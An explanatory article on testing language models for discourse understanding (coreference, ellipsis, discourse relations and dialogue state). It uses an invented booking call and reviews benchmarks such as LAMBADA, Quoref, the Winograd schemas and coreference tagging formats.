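# Testing language models on coreference, ellipsis, discourse relations and dialogue state

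## How sentences depend on their context

Coreference, ellipsis, discourse relations and dialogue state are four ways in which the meaning of a sentence depends on the sentences around it. Coreference links a pronoun such as "she" to the person it refers to elsewhere in the text. Ellipsis leaves out words that an earlier remark supplies, as in the reply "I did too". Discourse relations, such as cause, often connect two statements without any word marking them. Dialogue state is what a customer wants at a given point in a conversation, based on all their requests so far, with later changes overriding earlier ones. Linguists call connected text or conversation of more than one sentence a discourse. Zhu, Moniz and colleagues (2024) treat all four as parts of discourse understanding and test language models on them together in *Can Large Language Models Understand Context?*

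A short invented phone call involves coreference, ellipsis, discourse relations and dialogue state. A customer speaks the odd-numbered lines, and a clerk at a booking service speaks the even-numbered ones.

1. "I'm looking for a cheap Korean restaurant in the centre, for Friday."
2. "The Lantern would suit you, and it has a table at seven."
3. "My sister knows the place. She loved the tofu stew."
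4. "Most people do. Shall I book the table?"
5. "Yes, but for Saturday instead. She works late on Fridays."
6. "The restaurant has one table left on Saturday, at eight."
7. "We'll take it. One of my cousins can't eat nuts, but I forget which."
8. "I'll warn the kitchen."

Someone who heard only line 5 would learn that a woman works late on Fridays and that somebody prefers Saturday for something. The rest of the line's meaning has to come from the other lines.

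### Mentions and coreference

A mention is a stretch of text that refers to something. "The Lantern", "it" in line 2, "the place" and "the restaurant" are four mentions of one restaurant, so they corefer and form a coreference cluster. "My sister" and the two uses of "she" form another. A pronoun's antecedent is the expression it gets its meaning from, so "my sister" is the antecedent of "she". The antecedent usually comes before the pronoun, though English allows the reverse order, as in "Before she sat down, my sister ordered the stew."

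Coreference resolution is the task of finding the mentions in a text and grouping them into clusters, and even these eight lines present several difficulties. "I" refers to the customer in line 1 and to the clerk in line 4. "It" refers to the restaurant in line 2 and to a table in line 7. The clerk first offers a table at seven on Friday, but the customer ends up with a different one, at eight on Saturday. Mentions can also be nested. "My" refers to the customer, but "my sister", which contains it, does not.

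Some noun phrases refer to nothing in particular. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (2026) gives the example "Janet doesn't have a car", after which nobody can sensibly add "It is a Toyota". In line 1, a milder case, the customer describes a kind of restaurant without having one in mind, so "a cheap Korean restaurant" is not part of the Lantern's cluster even though the Lantern turns out to fit the description.

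A singleton is a mention that corefers with no other mention in the text, such as "the kitchen" in line 8. The customer accepts the phrase without any introduction because restaurants have kitchens, a step that Jurafsky and Martin call a bridging inference. The two mentions do not corefer, because the kitchen is not the restaurant. Singletons matter in a test because the right answer for them is "no link". Researchers train most coreference systems on the OntoNotes corpus, which does not annotate singletons, as *SPLICE* (2024), a paper on a coreference system that uses them, points out. Anyone who draws questions from OntoNotes therefore gets no ready-made list of the mentions that link to nothing.

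### Ellipsis

Ellipsis is the omission of words that the reader must recover from context. "Most people do" in line 4 leaves out "love the tofu stew". This is verb phrase ellipsis, in which the speaker drops a verb and what goes with it but, in English, keeps an auxiliary such as "do", "will" or "has". To fill the gap, the reader has to find the earlier phrase, called the antecedent, and change "loved" to "love", because the customer was talking about one woman in the past and the clerk is talking about people in general.

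Line 7 contains another kind, sluicing, which Chung, Ladusaw and McCloskey (2011) define as the ellipsis of everything in a question except the question phrase. "I forget which" stands for "I forget which of my cousins can't eat nuts". The antecedent clause contains a phrase, "one of my cousins", that corresponds to "which". Chung and colleagues call this subtype merger. In the other subtype, sprouting, the antecedent clause has no such phrase, as in "My sister is late, but I don't know why."

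Gapping omits the verb from the second of two joined clauses and keeps the words on either side of it, as in "One cousin ordered the stew and the other the dumplings." The fragment in line 5, "Yes, but for Saturday instead," is looser and stands for a whole request to book a table at the Lantern.

Zero pronouns, which are omitted subjects or objects that refer to something, involve both ellipsis and coreference. They are common in Chinese, Japanese, Italian and Spanish. Readers can often work out the missing pronoun from the verb ending (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*), but the ending does not always show who the person is. The Spanish verb "dice" can mean "he says" or "she says". Jurafsky and Martin cite a machine translation of an El País article about a woman professor that rendered "dice" as "he says", because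 choosing the right pronoun required information from an earlier sentence.

The forms of ellipsis differ between languages, so translating an English test set will not produce a usable Dutch one. Van Craenenbroeck and Temmerman's *Ellipsis in natural language* shows that English speakers can say "Susan has read *War and Peace*, but Maria hasn't", whereas the word-for-word equivalents in Dutch, French and German are ungrammatical. Some omissions also have no antecedent in the text, as when a surgeon says "Scalpel!" and relies on the setting of the operating theatre to make the meaning clear. For a test of context, the useful items are those where an annotator can point to the words that fill the gap.

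Linguists disagree about whether an ellipsis contains silent grammatical structure or only a meaning. Test designers can usually ignore this disagreement, because a test checks whether a system recovers the right meaning, not how the grammar represents it.

### Discourse relations

Sentences in a discourse share people and things, but they also follow one another for a reason, and readers look for that reason. *Discourse Coherence* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with two borrowed examples. If we read that Jane took a train from Paris to Istanbul and had to attend a conference, the second statement gives the reason for the first. If we read that John took the same train and likes spinach, we have to look for a connection, such as a spinach shortage in France.

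A discourse relation is a link between two stretches of text, such as reason, contrast or sequence in time. The relation is explicit when a connective such as "because", "although" or "but" marks it. In line 7, "but" marks the contrast between the cousin's allergy and the customer's failure to remember whose it is. The relation is implicit when no connective appears. In line 5, the customer asks for Saturday and then gives the reason for the change without using "because": "She works late on Fridays."

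Annotators of the Penn Discourse TreeBank, a widely used corpus, mark implicit relations in two steps. They first choose a connective that could have stood between the two sentences, such as "because" but not "although" in line 5, and then label its sense. They need the second step because some connectives are ambiguous. "Since", for example, can express time or cause. How often writers leave relations unmarked varies by language. According to Jurafsky and Martin, explicit connectives mark 47% of the discourse relations in English and only 22% in Chinese.

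Line 5 also shows how hard it is to test one phenomenon alone. The second sentence explains the first only if "she" is the customer's sister and the sister is coming to dinner, which nobody in the call says. If a system misses the explanation, one wrong answer is not enough to tell whether it failed on the pronoun, the inference about dinner or the discourse relation.

### Dialogue state

A booking service needs to know what to book. Its designers describe the task by a set of slots, such as food, price, area and day, each of which takes a value. The idea goes back to GUS, a travel-planning system of 1977. The dialogue state is the set of slot-value pairs that records what the user currently wants. It covers the whole conversation up to that point, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, stress, and not only the latest sentence. For the phone call it develops like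 this:

| After line | Food | Price | Area | Day | Restaurant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Korean | cheap | centre | Friday | – | – |
| 3 | Korean | cheap | centre | Friday | – | – |
| 5 | Korean | cheap | centre | Saturday | The Lantern | seven |
| 7 | Korean | cheap | centre | Saturday | The Lantern | eight |

Line 3 doesn't change the dialogue state, because praising the stew is not yet a request. In line 5, "Saturday" replaces "Friday", and the system must overwrite the old value without losing the food, the price or the area. The same line adds a restaurant that the customer never names. The customer's "Yes" accepts the clerk's offer, so the restaurant's name comes from line 2. Similarly, "We'll take it" in line 7 contains no time, so a system can find "eight" only by linking "it" to the table in line 6.

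One cell in that table is debatable, because the customer who says "Yes, but for Saturday instead" may want seven o'clock on Saturday or may not have decided on a time. Annotators need a written rule for such cases, and a model that follows a different but reasonable rule will lose marks. The loss can be large, because the usual score for this task counts a turn as wrong unless every slot is right.

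### Pretrained, prompted and fine-tuned models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers have the model predict billions of tokens of text, one at a time, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The resulting model, called a base model, can generate text but has not been trained on any particular task.

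Prompting means giving the model text to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples, such as two short dialogues with their correct states. Researchers call the effect of these examples in-context learning, though the model's weights don't change and the effect disappears when the conversation ends. The examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the expected form of the answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that even examples with wrong answers can improve a system's results.

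Base models are poor at following instructions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers address this with instruction tuning, which continues the training on a large collection of instructions and suitable responses across many tasks, so that the model gets better at following instructions in general.

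Fine-tuning in the narrower sense is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of a single task, such as texts in which annotators have marked every coreference cluster. Developers may update all the weights, or freeze them and train only a small added part. A prompted model is a pretrained model that gets instructions, with or without a few examples, and no further training on the task.

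In practice, it is hard to verify that a model has not been trained on coreference. *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how developers often build instruction-tuning collections by using templates to convert existing labelled datasets into instructions and responses. A chat model that nobody deliberately fine-tuned on coreference may therefore have been trained on thousands of coreference questions, possibly from the same corpus as the test. If its developers have not published the training data, outsiders cannot rule this out, so a good score from a "prompted" model may partly reflect such training.

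### What a score is evidence of

A test score is a share of correct answers or a more elaborate average, which is different from the ability that people care about. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models.

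*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two ways a test can go wrong, construct underrepresentation and construct irrelevance. Underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. A set of pronoun questions with no ellipsis would be a poor test of context understanding. It would be a poor test even of pronouns if every item resembled "Who works late on Fridays?", which a system could answer by elimination because the sister is the only woman in the phone call. Irrelevance means that something outside the ability affects the score. A model might track the booking correctly and still fail because it wrote "8 pm" where the answer key has "eight".

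Comparing scores across tests is a partial check on what a test measures. Models' scores on two coreference tests should correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with their scores on an unrelated test, such as geography trivia (discriminant validity). If the coreference scores correlate just as strongly with the trivia scores, they may reflect little more than general skill at benchmarks. Concluding from a score that a model understands context is an inference, and the test's design needs to support it.

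The test builder first checks that nobody can answer the items from a single sentence, then turns annotated text into questions that a generative model can answer. The scoring method differs for coreference, ellipsis, discourse relations and dialogue state. A builder with access to a model's internal activations can also look there for traces of the same information. The builder then compares prompted with fine-tuned systems and finally decides how much the scores show about context understanding.

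## Checking that a test needs more than one sentence

Many well-known language tests contain few items that require a model to link sentences. GLUE, a suite of nine English tasks released in 2018, was for a time the usual way to compare language models. In one task the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another whether a sentence from a film review is positive. In the other seven it reads two texts and decides, for example, whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one statement follows from another. Most of these pairs don't come from a continuous passage, so a model can do well by comparing the two texts directly, and it rarely has to trace a pronoun back to someone mentioned several sentences earlier.

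SuperGLUE (2019), the harder successor to GLUE, includes some tasks with whole paragraphs, but the answer may depend on only one sentence in the paragraph. *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020) identifies three SuperGLUE tasks that involve discourse: judging whether one text follows from another, choosing a plausible cause or effect, and filling a gap in a news story. It notes that none of them was designed exclusively to test discourse. A model could therefore have a high average score on such a suite and still have a poor grasp of context.

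### DiscoEval and LAMBADA

Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019), in *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations*, argued that existing benchmarks mostly measured what a model knew about stand-alone sentences. They built DiscoEval, which has seven groups of tasks. Three use human labels for discourse relations, with explicit connectives such as "but" deleted from the input. In another, the model gets five consecutive sentences with one moved to the front and must predict where it belongs. In two others, the model must judge whether a pair of sentences is in the right order and whether one of six sentences comes from a different text. Chen and colleagues took the outside sentence from a Wikipedia article with similar categories to make it hard to spot.

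In the last task, a model must decide from a single sentence whether it comes from the abstract or the middle of a scientific paper. The results may well reveal something about how people write abstracts, but they cannot show that a model links sentences. A builder who trusted the suite's name would miss this.

DiscoEval was built to test sentence encoders, models that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. Chen and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output. Among the pretrained encoders, BERT (2018) did best on DiscoEval, while ELMo was strong on SentEval, an older suite of mostly sentence-level tasks. In both models, the later layers worked best on DiscoEval and the early layers worked best on SentEval. A developer who relied on a sentence-level suite could therefore have chosen the wrong model and the wrong layer for discourse work.

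Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, had already tackled the problem more directly, by testing on people whether each item needed its context. LAMBADA asks a model to predict the last word of a passage from a novel. A passage consists of a target sentence and the sentences before it, as many complete ones as it takes to reach 50 tokens. Paperno and colleagues first threw out every passage whose last word had a probability of 0.00175 or more according to any of four simple language models. A random sample of the rest went to human readers, in three steps:

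1. One person read the whole passage and had to guess the last word exactly.
2. A second person did the same and also had to be right.
3. Up to ten further people saw only the target sentence and had three guesses each. If any of them found the word, the passage was out.

About one passage in 25 survived, which left 10,022 at an average cost of $1.24 each. Step 2 is there because a pilot study showed that a single reader who answered correctly might be lucky or unusually able.

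None of the 2016 language models got more than 1% right, although several got 15 to 22% on unfiltered passages from the same novels. Later models score far higher, but the selection rule is still useful because it shows that people need the wider passage. However, a model may use that passage in a much cruder way than people do. In more than 80% of the passages the missing word occurs earlier in the text, compared with less than 15% before the human filtering, and 48% of the missing words are names. A program that picked a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%, better than every language model in the study.

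### Removing the context

Someone building a test today can run LAMBADA's third step on a model. They ask the model every question twice, once with the full text and once with only the sentence the question is about, and compare the scores.

Suppose a builder has written 200 questions about the last line of a dialogue, each with four possible answers. These invented results show how one model did:

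| | Right on last line alone | Wrong on last line alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with whole dialogue | 90 | 74 | 164 |
| Wrong with whole dialogue | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 98 | 102 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 82% to 49% when the model sees only the last line of the dialogue. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must be able to answer many of the 200 questions without the earlier lines. If it can work out *k* answers from the last line and guesses the rest, then *k* + (200 − *k*)/4 = 98, and *k* is 64. If it also gets those 64 right when it sees the whole dialogue, it correctly answers 100 of the 136 questions that do need context, or about 74%. That is a fairer measure of its use of context than the original 82%.

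The builder still has to find the 64 questions, because about 34 of the 98 correct answers were lucky guesses. Asking each question four times, with the options in a different order, helps because a random guesser gets all four right only once in 256 attempts. But models tend to favour the most likely-sounding option instead of guessing at random. If the builder deletes every question where that option is correct, the most likely-sounding answer will always be wrong in the remaining test, which will penalise models for a sensible tendency. LAMBADA has a version of this problem, and Paperno and colleagues acknowledge that their filter made standard language models bound to fail. Rewriting the options so that all four sound plausible is slower but safer.

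Removing context can also help a model by taking away irrelevant text. Li and Carenini (2025) saw both effects in a task from *BeDiscovER*, a large collection of discourse tests. The model reads a news article with two events marked and chooses how they are related in time, such as "before" or "after". In one dataset the events are in the same sentence or neighbouring ones, and in the other they are far apart. Li and Carenini report that when they cut the articles down to the sentences containing the two events, scores rose by 2 to 3 points on nearby events and fell by 2 to 9 points on distant ones.

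GPT-5-mini, set to reason at length, is a clear example. It labelled 43.4% of nearby pairs correctly with the full article and 45.2% with the cut version, but its accuracy on distant pairs fell from 36.7% to 27.9%. (The captions on the detailed tables for distant events swap the two conditions, but the main results, which come from full articles, agree with the summary.) DeepSeek-R1 was an exception and gained nearly 4 points on distant pairs as well with the cut version.

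A builder should look at near and distant items separately, since a gain on one can offset a loss on the other in the average. It also makes sense to add a third condition that replaces the context with an unrelated text of the same length. If the score drops as far with the unrelated text as with no text, the model was using what the context contained.

### Pairs that differ in one element

Removing the context deletes the relevant words and everything around them, while a paired item changes only the relevant words. In the phone call about the restaurant, the clerk offers a table at the Lantern and the customer answers, "Yes, but for Saturday instead." A test builder can write a second version in which the clerk offers the Anchor and every other word stays the same, then ask where the customer wants to eat in each version.

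A model that ignores the clerk's line will give the same answer to both questions in a pair and get one right. Scoring each question separately gives it 50%, while scoring a pair as correct only when both answers are right gives it 0%, so scoring by pair is better. The changed word must not bring other clues with it. For instance, changing the customer's sister to a brother would also change "she" to "he", and the model might rely on the pronoun.

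Pairs can also keep the answer the same and vary the difficulty. *Ellipsis-Dependent Reasoning* (Hardt, 2023) compares "Harold did too" with the same statement written out in full, so any gap in accuracy is due to the ellipsis.

### Shortcuts in the wording

A model may need the paragraph to answer a question without having to link the mentions that the test builder had in mind. This happens most often when the question repeats words from the text, so the model can find the matching sentence and pick the nearest suitable name.

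For *Quoref*, Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) collected over 24,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs and tried to exclude any that could be answered without linking two mentions of the same thing. They told paid workers to find two such mentions and write a question that required linking them. While a worker typed, a BERT model trained on an ordinary reading test tried to answer, and the worker could submit the question only if the model got it wrong.

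Dasigi and colleagues then read 100 of the questions and found that 78 required resolving coreference. The other 22 involved coreference that a reader could ignore. For example, one paragraph mentions only one city, Bristol, and later includes the phrase "the city was bombed". A reader asked which city was bombed can answer "Bristol" just by looking for a city.

They also trained models on the paragraphs without the questions. BERT then scored 29 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 66 when it saw the questions and 93 for people. Without the questions, it nearly always named whatever the paragraph mentioned most often. BERT still did this to some extent when it saw the questions. The first or most frequently mentioned entity in the paragraph made up 51% of its correct answers and 12% of its wrong ones.

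The BERT model that screened Quoref's questions would have scored zero on the finished set, because questions it answered correctly were rejected. The same kind of model, retrained on Quoref, reached 66. Screening with one model removes the shortcuts that model already uses, but training on the new data can teach it others. A follow-up, *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), introduced a smaller set with fewer such biases, and the scores of the leading Quoref systems dropped considerably on it. A builder should also read a sample by hand, as Dasigi and colleagues did, and publish the percentage of questions that need coreference. This takes little time and reveals problems that a baseline score can't.

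### The Winograd schemas

The best-known paired test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern published in 2012. In its classic pair, one sentence is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and the other replaces "feared" with "advocated". "They" refers to the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Grammar doesn't determine the referent, because both candidates are plural and both are people. The idea was that a system would need common sense about permits and protests to get both versions right.

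Language models offered another way to solve Winograd schemas. Researchers put each candidate in place of the pronoun and checked which resulting sentence the model gave the higher probability. Later they trained models on larger collections of similar sentences or prompted a model with the question. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scored 89% without worked examples. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), written by a group that included some of the challenge's creators, declared the challenge solved. It added, in a line Hardt quotes, that solving the schemas is no substitute for being able to reason with common sense.

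A narrower inference still looked sound. If the schemas are the hard cases of pronoun resolution, a system that masters them should also be good at the easy ones, such as "he" and "it" in ordinary documents. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, call this the challenge set assumption and state it in a testable form. Let U(A, C) be the score of system A on challenge set C, and let D be another dataset for the same task. The assumption is that the system with the higher score on C also has the higher score on D, so if U(A, C) > U(B, C), then U(A, D) > U(B, D).

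To compare like with like, Porada and Cheung put 11 datasets into the schema format: a short text, a pronoun and two candidates, one of them wrong. For documents annotated with coreference, the text was the pronoun's sentence and the two before it, and the wrong candidate was another mention from that text. The prompted system was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, with 32 worked examples. Its opponent was Maverick, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the OntoNotes corpus to resolve coreference. One dataset had only 33 usable items, so they left it out of their full table of results, which gives these accuracies for the other ten:

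| Test set | Source of the pronouns | Items | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | news, conversation, web | 1,642 | 96% | 87% |
| OntoGUM | mixed, including forums and video blogs | 236 | 90% | 84% |
| PreCo | texts from English exams | 2,248 | 94% | 88% |
| ARRAU | news and conversation | 411 | 90% | 87% |
| GAP | Wikipedia | 832 | 88% | 77% |
| KnowRef | forum posts altered by rules | 3,061 | 87% | 73% |
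| DPR | written as schemas | 558 | 78% | 82% |
| SuperGLUE version | mostly Winograd schemas | 146 | 73% | 77% |
| Winograd schemas | written as schemas | 180 | 71% | 82% |
| Winogrande (people only) | written as schemas | 209 | 60% | 80% |

Maverick scores higher than Llama on the first five sets, which contain pronouns from real documents, and Llama scores higher on the last four. KnowRef was meant to be schema-like, but Maverick does better on it, perhaps because its sentences originally came from real forum posts. The assumption did hold in a comparison with an older, rule-based system from Stanford, which prompted models generally beat on both kinds of text.

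The 4-point gap on the SuperGLUE version amounts to about six questions, and many of that version's questions also appear among the Winograd schemas, so the two rows are not independent. The 20-point gap on Winogrande is much less likely to be due to chance. The OntoNotes row favors Maverick, which trained on that corpus, because the test texts share much of their vocabulary with the training texts. When Porada and Cheung tried a version of Maverick trained on PreCo instead, its accuracy on OntoNotes fell to 71%, well below Llama's. However, the OntoNotes-trained version also beat Llama on PreCo, ARRAU and GAP, none of which it had trained on.

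Llama may do better only because it has seen the schemas before. Porada and Cheung cite an estimate that up to 30% of the test items may be in the data that such models train on, which would inflate Llama's score on the sets where it wins. But a similar check finds almost no leakage for Winogrande, where Llama's lead is largest.

It is less clear why the ranking flips. Porada and Cheung suspected that Llama was making too little use of gender and number, which often show what an ordinary pronoun refers to but never settle a schema. Adding this information to the prompt barely changed accuracy on ARRAU's development items, which was 86% without it, 87% with gender and 85% with number. They also suggested, but did not test, that the right answer in a schema is the name that best replaces the pronoun. Filling a gap with a likely word is close to what language models do in pretraining. In ordinary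 text, the name that fits the gap best is not always the one the writer meant.

The study shows that a higher score on Winograd schemas does not guarantee better pronoun resolution in documents. A team that chose between these two systems by their Winograd scores would have picked the worse one for news or Wikipedia. The study does not show that Llama is bad at ordinary pronouns, since it scored higher on OntoNotes (87%) than on the schemas (82%). The results also don't set a limit for prompted models in general. Porada and Cheung say that other prompts might do better and that they expect larger models to improve, and much stronger models have appeared since. Porada (2025) retells the study in the third chapter of a thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, and recommends treating schemas and annotated documents as complementary and reporting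 both.

Neither schemas nor examples from real documents necessarily test links between sentences. Most schemas fit into a single sentence, and examples from real documents can too. In one from OntoNotes, the Bush administration says that minors have no right to an abortion without the consent of "their" parents, and the minors are in the same sentence as the pronoun. Porada and Cheung also found that giving the models the whole document instead of three sentences made only a marginal difference. Anyone who draws pronoun questions from these corpora still has to run the removal check on every item, and will probably have to discard many.

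## Turning annotated text into questions for a generative model

A coreference corpus stores clusters as lists of word positions, a discourse corpus stores a label for each pair of sentences, and a dialogue corpus stores a table of slots and values for each turn. A generative model takes and returns text, so the test builder has to write a prompt that asks for the annotation in words or symbols, and a program that converts the reply into a form that can be compared with the gold labels. Builders can turn the same corpus into very different tests, and the same model can get very different scores on them.

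### One passage in six formats

In the restaurant phone call, the clerk says, "The Lantern would suit you, and it has a table at seven," and the customer replies, "My sister knows the place. She loved the tofu stew." An annotator who numbers the words and punctuation marks from 0 would record three clusters, one for the restaurant at 0–1, 7 and 17–18 ("The Lantern", "it", "the place"), one for the customer at 4 and 14 ("you", "My"), and one for the sister at 14–15 and 20 ("My sister", "She"). "A table at seven" and "the tofu stew" are singletons.

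The table shows six ways of asking about these clusters.

| Format | What the builder asks | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | What does "the place" refer to? A. My sister, B. a table at seven, C. The Lantern, D. no antecedent | C |
| Direct question | Which place does the sister know? | The Lantern |
| Inline tagging | Copy the text and write a cluster number after each mention. | The Lantern (1) would suit you (2), and it (1) has… |
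| Structured output | Give cluster numbers for: The Lantern, you, it, My, My sister, the place, She | `[1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 3]` |
| Free rewriting | Rewrite "She loved the tofu stew" so that it makes sense alone. | The customer's sister loved the tofu stew at the Lantern. |
| Comparing probabilities | Nothing; the builder reads off how probable the model finds "My sister knows the Lantern" and "My sister knows the table at seven" as replies. | The Lantern sentence is more probable. |

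Multiple choice is the easiest format to score, and even weak models can usually answer with a letter. But the model only has to recognise the Lantern among the options, and with four options a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If the builder lists every mention in the text as an option, "it" becomes a second correct answer, and the scorer has to accept either.

A direct question makes the model produce the name itself. The wording can still help the model, because "Who loved the tofu stew?" reveals that the answer is a person. Replies also vary more than the answer key does. "The restaurant" is a fair answer to the question about the place, although the word doesn't occur in these two lines. "It" belongs to the right cluster but is weak evidence that the model identified the place.

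In inline tagging, the model marks all the clusters at once. It has to find the mentions as well as link them, unless the builder marks them beforehand. Le and Ritter (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Robust Coreference Resolvers?*, put each mention in brackets with a blank after it, and the model filled in the cluster number. In a preliminary comparison on OntoNotes, with gold mentions supplied, this format scored 81 out of 100, while separate questions about the mentions scored 61. An older rule-based program from Stanford scored 72, so the language model beat it only with tagging. Tagging fails when the model alters the text it is supposed to copy, for example by skipping a sentence or forgetting to close a bracket.

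Structured output is compact, and a program can check its form. In the prompt from *What's the Point?* (2026), a paper on sign language processing, the model has to return exactly as many items as there are mentions and may write a dash when it is unsure. Without such a check, one skipped mention shifts every later number by one place and ruins the list, even if the model understood the text well. JSON, a common notation for data, uses quotation marks to delimit text, so any quotation mark inside the text needs a backslash before it, as *LLMON* (2026) points out in proposing an alternative notation. In a novel or an interview, one missing backslash can make the whole reply unreadable to the scoring program.

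Free rewriting is the natural format for ellipsis because the model has to supply the missing words. But it allows many correct replies, and the model can make changes unrelated to context. *BioCoref* (2025) combines two formats to limit these problems. Its prompt instructs the model to list expressions such as "these proteins" in JSON, then rewrite the paragraph with each one replaced by what it refers to, without paraphrasing or reordering anything.

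Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to candidate answers requires no reply, so the model can't get an item wrong by failing to follow instructions. But the test builder needs access to the probabilities, and the method can only rank candidates the builder supplies.

### Four prompts from one benchmark

Zhu and colleagues had to choose formats for all four phenomena, and the formats had to work for models with as few as 125 million parameters. Their prompts contain these parts:

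| Task | Parts of the prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | instruction, text with one mention marked, options, question, the word "Answer" | a letter |
| Dialogue state | slots with descriptions and permitted values, instruction, previous state, conversation | JSON with the slots that changed |
| Discourse relations | instruction, description of four relations, two stretches of text, question, four options | a letter |
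| Query rewriting | instruction, conversation | a sentence |

For coreference, the options are all the gold mentions in the document plus "no antecedent". Zhu and colleagues chose multiple choice because smaller models can't write out a whole annotated document. They then combined the answers for each document to apply the usual cluster scores. With this method, one wrong answer can cause many errors. If a model links "She" to "The Lantern", the sister and the restaurant become a single entity.

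In the dialogue prompt, the model has to output only the changes to the dialogue state. When the customer in the phone call says, "Yes, but for Saturday instead," the right reply is `{"day": "Saturday", "restaurant": "The Lantern", "time": "seven"}`. The prompt already contains the previous state, including the customer's request for Korean food, so it tests updating more than memory. If that previous state comes from the model's own earlier replies rather than from the annotators, an early mistake can persist to the end of the call. To save space, Zhu and colleagues list only the slots relevant to the conversation, which also shows the model what the conversation is about.

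The discourse prompt instructs the model to pick the most likely connective from a list of connective words, but the options are the relation classes Temporal, Contingency, Comparison and Expansion, not words such as "but" or "because". The descriptions of the four classes partly make up for this, but the mismatch could still cause wrong answers.

In query rewriting, the model rewrites the user's last remark so that it can be understood without the rest of the dialogue. In one example, a user asks for Forbes, the assistant asks which Forbes, and the user says "Publishing Division". The correct rewrite is "Forbes of Publishing Division". The instructions also include fixing grammatical errors and disfluencies, so the score partly measures copy-editing.

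### Why gold mentions make coreference easier

Finding the mentions is a large part of coreference resolution, so a prompt that lists the gold mentions does part of the task for the model. OntoNotes leaves out singletons, so the model can also infer that every mention on the list has at least one partner. In the phone call, the list would leave out "a table at seven" and "the tofu stew". A model that had worked out the restaurant and customer clusters would have only "My sister" and "She" left, and could pair them without reading the sentence.

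Le and Ritter measured how much gold mentions help by running GPT-4 on OntoNotes with two sets of mentions. GPT-4 scored 62.9 with mentions from the rule-based program and 88.4 with gold ones. The rule-based program improved from 58.6 to 72.9 with gold mentions, so GPT-4's lead grew from about 4 points to about 16.

They also asked InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, to list the mentions itself. It scored 46.5 against the rule-based program's 76.6, and found only 19% of the gold mentions that were neither names nor pronouns. Some of its errors are debatable. In a news passage about Bill Clinton, it was marked wrong for adding "January 1992" and "Larry King". A reader would probably accept both as referring to something, but the gold annotation leaves them out, so counting them as errors penalises the model for not knowing an annotation convention. In *Assessing the Capabilities of Large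 Language Models in Coreference*, Gan, Poesio and Yu (2024) similarly concluded from manual and automatic analyses that language models understand coreference very well, but that it is hard to turn this into top scores on traditional benchmarks.

Supplying gold mentions is reasonable when the test builder wants to test linking alone. If the corpus annotates singletons, adding them to the list of mentions makes it harder for the model to answer by elimination.

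### How tags change the score

As recently as 2025, Novák and colleagues wrote that no widely accepted practice had emerged for writing coreference into plain text. They organise a yearly shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same corpora, and they designed a text format for it. Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026), in *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, compared that format with three of their own. The sentence "My sister knows the place" looks like this in each:

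```
Organisers:  My|[e2],[e3 sister|e3] knows the|[e1 place|e1] .
Verbose:     <ent id=COREF_3><ent id=COREF_2>My</ent> sister</ent> knows <ent id=COREF_1>the place</ent> .
Short:       <ent3><ent2>My</ent> sister</ent> knows <ent1>the place</ent> .
Headword:    My<ent2> sister<ent3> knows the place<ent1> .
```

The headword is the main word of a phrase, such as "sister" in "my sister". For each format, Bourgois and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters for one pass through 27 datasets in 19 languages. The scores are averages of CoNLL F1, the standard coreference measure, on development data. The token counts are for a made-up sentence that takes 10 tokens without tags.

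| Format | Tokens | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' | 29 | 48.2 |
| Verbose tags | 56 | 45.3 |
| Short tags | 35 | 51.0 |
| Headword only | 26 | 54.4 |

Short tags beat the organisers' format by 2.8 points although they use more tokens, which suggests that clear boundaries help. Verbose tags mark the boundaries just as clearly but score lowest, probably because of their length. In the headword row, the system also cleaned its output as it went and renumbered entities. Short tags with the same additions scored 51.4, so the headword format itself added about 3 points.

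Gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Eight training runs of the shared task's 2024 winner that differed only in random initialisation gave average scores with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, although that system was much stronger. The ranking is less certain to hold for other models. Bourgois and colleagues assumed that it would carry over to the 27-billion-parameter model they entered in the competition. They tested formats only on a fine-tuned model, so a prompted one might do better with different tags.

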